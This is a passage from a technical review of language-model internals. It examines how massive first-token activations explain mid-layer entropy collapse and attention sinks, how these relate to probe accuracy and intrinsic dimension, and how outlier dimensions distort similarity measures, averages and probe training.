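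Much of the correlation with entropy follows directly from the theorem, because the entropy must be low once the first token has a large enough norm. It was less predictable that the first token would account for nearly all of the effect. In Pythia 410M, $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$ throughout the collapsed layers, and the measured entropy almost matched the upper bound. We can't learn much about the other tokens from this match, because when $p$ is close to 1, the bound and the true entropy are both close to zero however the remainder is distributed.

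The theorem depends on the ratio of lengths, so a model can also reach low entropy by shortening the other tokens' vectors instead of lengthening the first token's. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with long vectors, and the early layers shorten every vector except the first token's. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include GPT-OSS among the models with the pattern and suspect that massive activations still cause its compression, whereas Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it. The ratio may resolve this disagreement, because a first token's vector can be much longer than the others without any entry large enough to meet the usual definition of a massive activation.

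To test whether the massive activation causes the compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the ablation from the previous section, which removes one feed-forward layer's output to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's length then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

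The amount of compression left is harder to judge because the researchers give these values in bits but label the same measure "normalized entropy" in their plots of the six models. That label usually means a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of only 1.4, while half of the maximum would be an effective rank of 10 for a prompt of 100 tokens. In both cases, the vectors were still far from evenly spread, so the ablation removed the drop in the middle layers but did not show that the other tokens vary in many directions.

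The ablation also changed those other tokens, because removing the sinks forced the heads to put their attention elsewhere, which altered every later vector. The entropy measured after the ablation may therefore differ from the entropy of the ordinary tokens in the intact model.

### Sinks without huge values

Despite an apparent conflict, the ablation result is compatible with the training runs in the previous section, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept massive activations small and the sinks survived. This is because the ablation edited a finished model, while those runs trained new ones.

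Llama 3 8B had massive activations during its training, so its heads learned queries that match the key of a first token with huge values. Removing those values afterward changes the key but not the queries, and the heads cannot adapt. A model trained under a limit on large values adjusts all its weights during training, so it can learn other ways to make the first token's key stand out. McClendon and colleagues note that massive activations also do not form if the architecture includes learnable biases that serve the same function.

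Shi and colleagues found that in finished models, sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, which fits the ablation. Even in these models, massive activations are less closely tied to sinks than to entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention cases in which sinks persisted after the compression had disappeared, and when they capped the massive activations in Pythia 410M at various levels, the sinks responded less predictably than the entropy did. A long enough row lowers the entropy of any matrix, but sinks depend on what the heads have learned.

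Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe their findings as complementing this account, and their retrained models could be used to test it. If the first token's vector has an ordinary length in one of these models, the theorem gives no reason to expect a compression valley, and any valley that appeared would have to come from the other tokens.

### What remains without the first token

The most direct test would be to run an intact model, leave the first token out of the matrix and recompute the entropy. Neither Skean and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report doing this, and no later paper appears to have done it. Several later measurements use centred data, and one also rescales the tokens.

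Subtracting the average token vector (centring) does not remove the collapse. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the variance was distributed after centring in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the middle layers of every model, essentially all of the variance lay in one direction. The Llama and Mistral models were close to this state from the first layers, while the Qwen models reached it later. This is consistent with where massive activations begin, at layer 2 in Mistral-7B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B.

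Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the middle layers distil the input into compact, abstract signals. To check whether a few outlier dimensions were driving their results, they limited the five dimensions with the highest variance, and the ranking of the models did not change. But the largest dimension in that data held only about 9% of the variance on average, so the check cannot apply to the middle layers, where one direction holds nearly all the variance.

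In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, centring the vectors within each prompt. In all 14 models, effective rank was lowest in the interior of the network. Eliasof interprets this as a stage in which the model compresses the whole prompt before it compares the answers. But the worked example shows that a huge first token would produce the same minimum after centring.

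Another of Eliasof's experiments is evidence against a literal collapse. Altering the vectors of one answer option around the compressed layers could change which option the model later preferred. The options must therefore still have separate representations there, and later layers must be able to use them. This is compatible with an effective rank near 1, because the ordinary tokens can differ in many directions that together account for less than 1% of the squared length.

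A small comparison in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Wang centred about 31,000 token vectors, each with 1,024 entries, from 256 texts run through Qwen3-0.6B. At layer 14 of 28, one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the effective rank was 1.06. When Wang instead scaled every vector to the same length before centring, the top direction's share fell to 5.8% and the effective rank rose to 309.

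At the last layer, the effective rank was about 192 with or without rescaling, because Wang took those vectors after the model's final RMSNorm, which had already given them similar lengths. So after rescaling, the tokens in the middle layer varied in more directions than those at the last layer, which is the opposite of a valley.

This is strong evidence that unequal lengths cause most of the apparent collapse in that model. It may not hold for a single prompt, because Wang pooled tokens from many texts, and each text might occupy only a few directions while the whole collection occupies hundreds. Wang also measured only two layers of one small model, and so could have missed a milder dip relative to the early layers.

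Rescaling is also justified because RMSNorm does almost the same thing before every block, so the rescaled vectors are closer than the raw ones to what the blocks receive. In that input, the first token's vector is about as large as the others, although its direction is unusual.

The measured rank also depends on which statistic is used. RankMe, a popular alternative to effective rank, uses the singular values instead of their squares, which gives long tokens much less weight. On Wang's raw vectors from layer 14, RankMe was about 120, while the effective rank was 1.06. In the example with 100 perpendicular tokens, RankMe would be about 20. Two papers can therefore report ranks for the same layer that differ by a factor of 100 only because they used different statistics.

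*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that entropy falls almost to zero in an ordinary model but not in one with narrower middle layers. The narrow layers may keep the ordinary tokens more varied, or they may only keep the first token's vector shorter. Entropy alone can't show which is happening, but a plot of the token vectors' lengths could.

The missing test should leave out every token with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these include the first full stop or line break as well as the first token. Even the smaller pair of values in that model, 802 and 477, gives a vector with a norm above 900. If the test leaves out only the first token, the full stop or line break will dominate the matrix instead. Comparing raw and centred entropy at each layer with both tokens left out would show how much of the valley comes from the ordinary tokens.

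### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a broader theory on these findings, in which a model's depth divides into three phases.

In the first phase, which covers up to about 20% of the model's depth, attention spreads over many tokens and mixes information between them. The researchers measured this spread with the entropy of the attention weights, which stayed above 0.7 in the earliest layers and fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appeared. In some models the phase lasts only one layer.

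In the second phase, from about 20% to 85% of the model's depth, the representations are compressed and attention sinks limit mixing. The strength of the sinks varies with the prompt, but the amount of mixing in the first phase hardly changes from one prompt to another.

In the last phase, the first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than 10 times, mostly because the other vectors grow. Many heads then attend to the current token or the one before it. Bloom 1.7B returns to broad mixing instead, which the researchers attribute to its different position encoding.

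The ordinary vectors start growing at about 40% to 60% of the depth, well before the blocks that cancel the massive activations. Since the entropy depends on the ratio $M/R$, it can start to recover while the massive activations are still in place. The valley can therefore start suddenly and end gradually.

The changes in attention were measured directly, and less mixing in the middle layers would affect every token. The claim about compression is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context and discard redundant detail, which would explain why those layers do well on embedding tasks. But the dominant direction in these matrices comes from the first token, whose vector contains nothing about the text that follows, so whatever the model has extracted from the prompt must be in the small part of the matrix that remains.

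Skean and colleagues offer a different argument for taking low entropy seriously. They prove that if every prompt has minimal entropy, the average vectors of different prompts are also less diverse. However, the proof assumes that all token vectors have the same length. Under that assumption, minimal entropy means that all tokens in a prompt have nearly the same vector, so the prompt's vectors retain little information. A massive activation violates this assumption, and entropy can then be close to zero even though the ordinary tokens' vectors remain distinct.

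## Do probes work better or worse in the compressed layers?

In many language models, probes are most accurate in the middle layers, where matrix entropy is also lowest. This link is too weak to support some researchers' conclusion that compression makes representations easier to read, because probes can also work well in models without a compression valley and can work poorly at the bottom of one.

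### Accuracy by depth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on every layer of five models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B), keeping the models' weights fixed. Four of the five datasets contained multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The fifth, SST-2, contained sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. They also tested each layer on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the models' depth, where it was 10–20% better than in early and late layers.

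Skean and colleagues ran 32 MTEB tasks on Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, covering classification, clustering and reranking (putting search results in order of relevance). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also read layers without a trained classifier, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to a layer's vector, as if the model had stopped there. On the multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy under the logit lens stayed flat until about 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply. Adding a learned correction for each layer made no meaningful difference. So on the same questions, a probe does best at depths where accuracy under the logit lens has only begun to rise.

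The researchers trained the probes fairly crudely, with one pass over the data, one random seed and the same learning rate at every layer. Ordinary tokens' vectors grow much longer in the second half of these models, and a learning rate that suits short vectors may not suit long ones. Part of the late decline could therefore come from how the probes were trained. The paper doesn't specify whether the probes read the last token or an average over all tokens, which would include the first token's huge vector.

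### Intrinsic dimension peaks in the same layers

By a different measure, intrinsic dimension, the middle layers are the least compressed part of the network. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five models have 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. They took 20-token sequences from three collections of text and kept only the last token's vector, because only that vector can contain information about the whole sequence. Each estimate used 10,000 sequences.

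The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the number of them within a distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Going from the $k$-th neighbour to the $2k$-th doubles the number of points, so

$$\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d \approx 2, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

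The dimension $d$ is about 10 if the $2k$-th neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the $k$-th, and about 35 if it is 2% farther away. Cheng and colleagues fitted $d$ to the ratios for all points at once and checked that the result was stable over a range of $k$.

The estimated dimensions were on the order of 10, far below 4,096, but they varied with depth. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or roughly 20% to 60% of the depth. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All the models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak developed during training.

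They then trained probes at every layer and compared the accuracy with the position of the main peak.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Accuracy around the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | The number of tokens | Starts a sharp fall at or just before its onset |
| Word Content | Which specific words the text contains | Falls, then tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether the sentence is grammatical | Reaches or nears its maximum |
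| Odd Man Out | Whether the sentence makes sense | Reaches or nears its maximum |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two events are in a plausible order | Reaches or nears its maximum |
| Film reviews | Positive or negative sentiment | Levels off |
| Online comments | Whether the comment is toxic | Levels off |

The first five tasks used small neural networks as probes, and the last two used linear classifiers. OPT is the most informative case because its intrinsic dimension peaks much later than in the other models, and its probe accuracy levels off later too. This makes it less likely that the two coincide only because both happen at some typical depth. But good probing doesn't require a high intrinsic dimension, since accuracy mostly stayed constant after the peak while the dimension fell.

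Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B appear in both this study and that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. In their middle layers, the entropy is close to zero while the intrinsic dimension is near its highest. These results are compatible because the entropy reflects the first token's huge activation in a single prompt, whereas the intrinsic dimension is calculated from only the last tokens of 10,000 prompts.

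A set of points can have low entropy without having a low intrinsic dimension. For example, if points are scattered through a long, thin tube, almost all their variance lies along the tube, so their entropy is low once they are centred. But if there are enough points, each one's nearest neighbours surround it, and the intrinsic dimension is close to three. This is because entropy depends on where most of the squared length lies, while intrinsic dimension depends on how neighbouring points spread out.

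Tokens with very long vectors can still distort an estimate of dimension if researchers include them. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an analysis that included the special tokens at the start or end of each protein, which have much longer vectors than the other tokens. Leaving them out increased the measured dimension at each layer, but the dimension still rose and then fell with depth.

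Earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, mostly on image and protein models, had linked meaning to a phase of falling dimension instead. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to methods, because the earlier study averaged over tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. They consider it an open question when high dimension helps and when low dimension does.

### Does compression cause good probing?

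Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that probes work better in the compressed layers, because features concentrated in a few dimensions are easier for a linear probe to find. As evidence, they note that the layers where probes perform best align precisely with the compressed phase.

The alignment is weak evidence because the compressed phase runs from about 20% to 85% of the depth, so a layer chosen at random has about a 65% chance of falling inside it. If the best layer in each of five models were chosen independently at random, all five would fall inside it about 12% of the time. The best layers are also unlikely to be random. The first layers have combined little information from different words, and the last ones specialize in predicting the next token, so we should expect a peak somewhere in between with or without compression.

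BERT and Mamba provide a stronger test because neither has a deep compression valley. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers still outperform the last layer in both, so good middle layers don't require a deep valley.

Llama 3 8B provides the opposite test because its first token has huge activations in almost every layer, so entropy is low almost from the start. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, probe accuracy on grammar and meaning in this model levelled off only during the peak in intrinsic dimension, several layers after the entropy had collapsed. This suggests that low entropy is not enough for good probing.

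The best evidence that compression helps probes comes from image models. Skean and colleagues compared five, and only AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had both a dip in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. In the other four (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose through to the last layer. But AIM is also the only one trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and this training could separately cause the dip and make the last layers less accurate.

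They also report that entropy and several other measures correlate strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. This adds little, because they used distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a high value could mean that low entropy goes with either better or worse performance. Almost any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will also correlate across 24 layers.

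The direct experiment would be to prevent the massive activation and retrain the probes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the ablations but didn't probe the altered models. If accuracy stayed the same, that would show the probes don't need compression to reach it. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the ablation also changes the other tokens' vectors.

### Poor embeddings at the entropy minimum

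In some newer models, the point of lowest entropy is a poor place to read meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a layer represents what a sentence means or only which words it contains. Each test compared three texts. In one, the first text was "Justin Fleming was originally from", the second was "Justin Fleming was native to", and the third kept most of the wording but named a different person. A layer passes if its vectors for the first two texts are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the third. The researchers ran 125,000 such comparisons, plus a harder set in which the third text changes only a detail, such as open pizza boxes to closed ones. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, and two models trained to produce embeddings.

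With vectors averaged over tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence similarity followed the same pattern, improving at first, falling at around 40–60% of the depth and usually peaking in the last few layers, though not always the very last. The dip occurred around where entropy reached its minimum and began to recover.

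This conflicts with the earlier finding by Skean and colleagues that MTEB scores peak between 25% and 75% of the depth. The choice of tasks explains some of the conflict, because their 32 tasks include clustering and reranking, which showed no dip in the new study either. Classification scores did dip in the new study, so the difference between the models probably matters too. Nobody has run both sets of tasks on both sets of models.

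The first token may also deepen the dip. Rizwan and colleagues averaged over every token of a text, and a first-token vector hundreds of times longer than the others would dominate that average. When they used only the last token, the success rate over the same layers stayed flat or rose slowly instead of falling.

Averaging can't explain some other results. The researchers trained linear probes to identify each token from its own vector, and these also did worst in the middle layers. So did probes in Gemma 3 12B that had to identify which meaning of an ambiguous word applied. The word-sense probes partly recovered in later layers but did no better there than in early ones.

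The weakest layers can still retain much information about words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in the middle layers, probes for a word's dictionary form had an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream, but only about 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of the attention blocks. This gap is consistent with the residual stream carrying information forward from earlier layers while the middle attention blocks add little about the word itself.

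Representations can get worse at mid-depth without any fall in matrix entropy. The embedding model KaLM, a modified Gemma 3, lets every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet Rizwan and colleagues found a similar weak region in its middle layers. BERT and Mamba also have no mid-depth fall in entropy, but their middle layers are good.

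### Stopping just before the collapse

Entropy-like measures collapse abruptly in Evo, a model trained on DNA instead of language. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) uses vectors from Evo to predict whether bacteria resist an antibiotic. Tai first measured the geometry of each of Evo's 32 layers on fragments of 50 bacterial genomes.

Effective rank rose to about 1,600 by layers 9 and 10, then fell sharply at layer 11. At the same layer, the largest activations jumped and a few tokens' vectors became much longer than the rest. The largest values increasingly occurred at the first token. Artificial sequences, such as a single repeated letter or random DNA, produced the same jump, so the jump comes from the model rather than the genomes.

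Tai chose layer 10 as the deepest stable layer. He cites the theory of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who place the best layers for embeddings inside the compressed phase, but he argues for stopping just before that phase.

His experiments can't settle which is right, because he never compared prediction accuracy across layers. He chose layer 10 for its geometry, for its consistency across random samples and for numerical reasons. Evo uses bfloat16, in which numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so large activations carry large rounding errors. The choice was sensible for his method, which summarized each genome with statistics such as the mean and maximum over all tokens, because a few tokens with huge activations could easily distort those statistics. But he didn't test whether leaving out those tokens would make layer 11 just as usable.

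Choosing layers by their entropy has worked in one application, speculative decoding, where a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The draft model often receives activations from a few of the large model's layers. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) chose three layers of Qwen3-4B whose combined activations had high entropy. The large model then accepted 1.6–2.2% more tokens per step than with the usual choice of layers, while a low-entropy set did worst.

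That result favours high entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression helps, but it is weak evidence about probing. The low-entropy set consisted of the first two layers and the last, which may be poor inputs for other reasons, and the high-entropy set also included the last layer. The researchers had also discarded 70% of the tokens and averaged the rest in blocks, so their entropy values aren't comparable with those of a whole prompt.

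### What an entropy curve is good for

A sudden drop in entropy usually comes from one token with very large activations, so someone training a probe should leave that token out when averaging activations across tokens at that layer or any later one. The drop isn't a reason to prefer or avoid the layer.

The curve can't identify the best layer for every probe, because it is roughly fixed for a given model, while the best layer depends on the property being probed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the drop begins at the same layer for any input, and Eliasof found that editing the prompts didn't move the low point. Probes are most accurate for sentence length in the first layers, while their accuracy for sentiment levels off near the middle. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that a linear probe for text complexity did best at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

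The exact layer may not matter much either. In that last example, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true scores was 0.766 at layer 4, 0.814 at layer 22 and 0.801 at layer 24. With differences this small, robustness on new kinds of input may be a better reason to choose a layer than accuracy on the original test set.

The reliable method is to train a probe at every layer and compare them on held-out data. This takes little compute, since a single run of the model produces the activations for all layers. If that isn't possible, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network is a reasonable first guess. It is within the range where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best accuracy and past the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found. In most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied, accuracy has levelled off by that point.

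## How a few large dimensions distort similarity, averages and probe training

Leaving out the first token doesn't remove outlier dimensions, which are large on every token. They can distort cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

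Take two vectors with 4,096 entries each. Both have 1,000 as their first entry. All the other entries are 1 in one vector and −1 in the other. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1{,}000^2 - 4{,}095}{1{,}000^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.992$$

The vectors look almost identical by cosine similarity, although they differ in 4,095 of their 4,096 dimensions. Without the first entry, their similarity would be −1. Scaling each vector to the same length, as RMSNorm does, doesn't change this, because cosine similarity ignores length.

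### GPT-2 and its contemporaries

Something close to this happens in early Transformers, as Timkey and van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They studied four models, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They calculated how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. Then they removed the dimensions that contributed most, recomputed the similarities and measured how much of the variation in the original values the new ones explained.

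| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the top dimension | Variation explained without the top dimension | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changes which tokens look similar. A large but constant dimension would push all similarities towards 1 but leave their order nearly intact, at least for vectors of similar length. The low percentages in the last two columns therefore mean that the large dimensions also vary a lot between tokens.

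Some of that variation comes from special tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 between tokens elsewhere in the text. The dimensions also responded strongly to full stops. Timkey and van Schijndel's term "rogue dimensions" therefore covers what later work separated into massive activations and outlier dimensions.

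Their remedy was standardization. For each dimension $j$, they subtracted its mean $\mu_j$ over many tokens and divided by its standard deviation $s_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

Standardization gives every dimension the same spread. One test compared the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings from four datasets. Standardizing improved agreement in nearly every layer, except for some early ones in BERT. Before standardization, the last layers seemed to lose much of the words' meaning. Afterwards, they matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was often enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied too much.

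The apparent decline in the last layers was thus largely an effect of the measure. Researchers who compare layers by cosine similarity, as in many retrieval and sentence-similarity tests, should repeat the comparison with standardized activations.

### Current models

Chakraborty and colleagues found that in eight newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the largest dimension held between 1% and 17% of the variance, with an average of about 9%. The top five dimensions together held about 19%. These figures describe the last layer, but people usually steer in the collapsed middle layers.

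Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the same share for vectors that each represent a whole text. It was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3% in Mistral-7B, and below 1% in nine of ten models trained to produce embeddings.

Parupudi then tested how well cosine similarity matched the labels in seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the nine models where the largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the average rank correlation was 0.32. It rose to 0.42 after Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, whereas removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions slightly reduced the correlation, so those directions held some useful information. Parupudi also tried leaving the vectors unchanged and comparing the rank order of their entries instead of the values.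 This raised the correlation by 0.05 in the first group and made no difference in the second.

Cosine similarity isn't always close to 1 in current models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average of about 0.2 between the last tokens of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Correcting for large dimensions also sometimes makes little difference. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), correcting for 14 rogue dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B changed the main result only from 0.72 to 0.71. The measures in that study were already centred, which removes the constant part of any large dimension.

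The choice of tokens can also make one model's outliers look much larger than another's. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports a maximum activation of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B, which is known to have massive activations on its first token. A likely explanation is that Llama's tokenizer adds a special start token before the text and Qwen's doesn't. If the measurements covered only tokens from the text itself, they would have included Qwen's first token but not Llama's.

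### Averages that measure prompt length

Massive activations cause a different problem when researchers average over the tokens of a prompt. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one dimension and the other tokens have values near zero. The average is then 50 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 40 for a prompt of 25. If the property of interest adds 1 to that dimension on every token, going from 20 to 25 tokens changes the average ten times as much as the property does.

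If malicious prompts in a dataset have 25 tokens and harmless ones have 20, the difference in means contains an error of −10 in this dimension, and collecting more prompts doesn't reduce it. Suppose maliciousness also shifts 50 ordinary dimensions by 1 each. The error then accounts for about two-thirds of the vector's squared length, and a probe built from it would mostly measure prompt length.

Matching the prompt lengths of the two groups removes the bias but leaves noise. If lengths in both groups are spread evenly between 15 and 25 tokens, each prompt's average in this dimension has a standard deviation of about 8.4. With 100 prompts per group, the difference in means has a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the real difference of 1. Standardizing the averages doesn't help, because it divides the noise and the real difference by the same number.

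Punctuation can have the same effect as length. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has massive activations. Even a value of 802 there would add about 40 to one dimension of an average over 20 tokens. A dataset that contrasts statements with questions could contain this difference.

Averaging works well if it leaves these tokens out. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging over the tokens a model generates gives a better text embedding than any single token. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a model read source documents, a question and another model's answer, and trained probes to detect unsupported claims in the answer. Averaging over only the answer's tokens beat reading a single token in all 28 combinations of model and layer, by at least 0.07 in AUROC, the probability that a random positive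 example scores higher than a random negative one.

Removing the start token from the input is a worse solution. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that this eliminates massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, but makes all the Gemma models tested worse at predicting text.

### When a difference in means is safe

A large value that is the same in every example cancels exactly in a difference in means. If the value instead varies between examples with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference in means keeps an error of typical size

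$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in each group. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, as noted earlier. In an average over 20 tokens, this becomes about 7. With 100 examples per group, the remaining error is about 1.0, or five times the size of a typical activation. Reducing it to the size of a typical activation would take about 2,500 examples per group.

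Paired prompts avoid most of this distortion. Two prompts that begin with the same token have identical vectors at that token, so its massive activation cancels when one prompt's average is subtracted from the other's, as long as the prompts are equally long. Tan and colleagues used paired prompts and took their vectors from the answer token, so they also avoided averaging over tokens.

Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's cancels only the nuisance signals that are equal in both groups. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes difference-in-means vectors for six traits, such as a model's awareness of being tested. One direction dominated all six vectors and seemed to represent only that the researchers had modified the prompt. They had modified the prompts in just one of the two groups, so the subtraction did not remove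 this signal.

Probes trained on the same traits had nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes found a separate direction for each trait. That may be true, but noise in the estimated weights would also bring the similarities close to zero.

### Why scale matters when a probe has a penalty

Standardizing the activations does not change what a linear probe can express. If a probe has weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ on the raw activations, a probe on the standardized ones gives exactly the same scores with

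$$w'_j = s_j w_j, \qquad b' = b + w \cdot \mu$$

So if training minimizes only the prediction error, and there is a single best solution, the resulting classifier is the same either way.

Most probes also have an L2 penalty, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to the error to keep the weights small. On standardized activations, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (w'_j)^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j s_j^2\, w_j^2$$

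Standardizing the activations changes the effective penalty on the raw weights, so it leads to a different probe. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation in either dimension to move the score by one point, the weights must be 0.01 and 1. On raw activations, the L2 penalty for the second weight is 10,000 times as large. The probe therefore relies on the outlier dimension even if the ordinary one predicts the property somewhat better. After standardization, both weights are 1 and receive the same penalty. Rathmayr and colleagues standardize for this reason.

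Large dimensions also affect probes trained without a weight penalty. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling all the weights then always reduces the training loss, so there is no finite best solution, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR*. The resulting probe therefore depends on when training stops and on the scale of the dimensions.

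Large dimensions can also slow gradient descent, because the largest stable step depends on the dimension with the largest values. In the example above, that step is about 10,000 times smaller than the one that would suit the ordinary dimension, so a short training run may hardly use the ordinary dimension. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, found that the spread of the dimensions differed substantially between layers. They standardized their activations because these differences could make comparisons between layers unreliable. They note that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations.

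The size of the accuracy gain from standardization is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared several probes on six models and six datasets. A standardized probe with a tuned penalty reached 86.6% accuracy at its best layer, while a difference in means on raw activations reached 82.7%. But a standardized probe with a fixed penalty reached only 83.6%, so most of the gain came from tuning. Rathmayr and colleagues also found a large gain from tuning, which raised their probes' AUROC on standardized activations from 0.79–0.85 to 0.89–0.90.

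In tests by Gao and colleagues, the difference in means had one advantage over the tuned probe. Its direction changed less on average when they repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples. But they measured the change by cosine similarity in the raw dimensions, so a single outlier dimension could have made the direction look more stable than it was.

A probe trained on standardized activations needs to be converted before it is used for steering. Gao and colleagues divide each weight by $s_j$, the scale used to standardize dimension $j$, which gives the probe's weights on the raw activations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also describes reapplying the scaling when turning a probe into a steering vector.

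Multiplying the probe's weights by $s_j$, instead of dividing, also produces a vector in the raw space. Adding this vector to the residual stream has the same effect as adding the probe's weights to the standardized activations. In a dimension with a standard deviation of 100, the multiplied and divided weights differ by a factor of 10,000. Dividing gives the direction that raises the probe's score fastest for a given length of vector, while multiplying concentrates the change in dimensions that already vary a lot. Neither is guaranteed to change the model's behaviour, so papers should specify which one they used.

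### Outlier dimensions carry information

The large dimensions that standardization scales down can be important to the model. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, and none had massive activations in that layer.

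The researchers set these dimensions to zero and had the models predict the next token in 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia 12B. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

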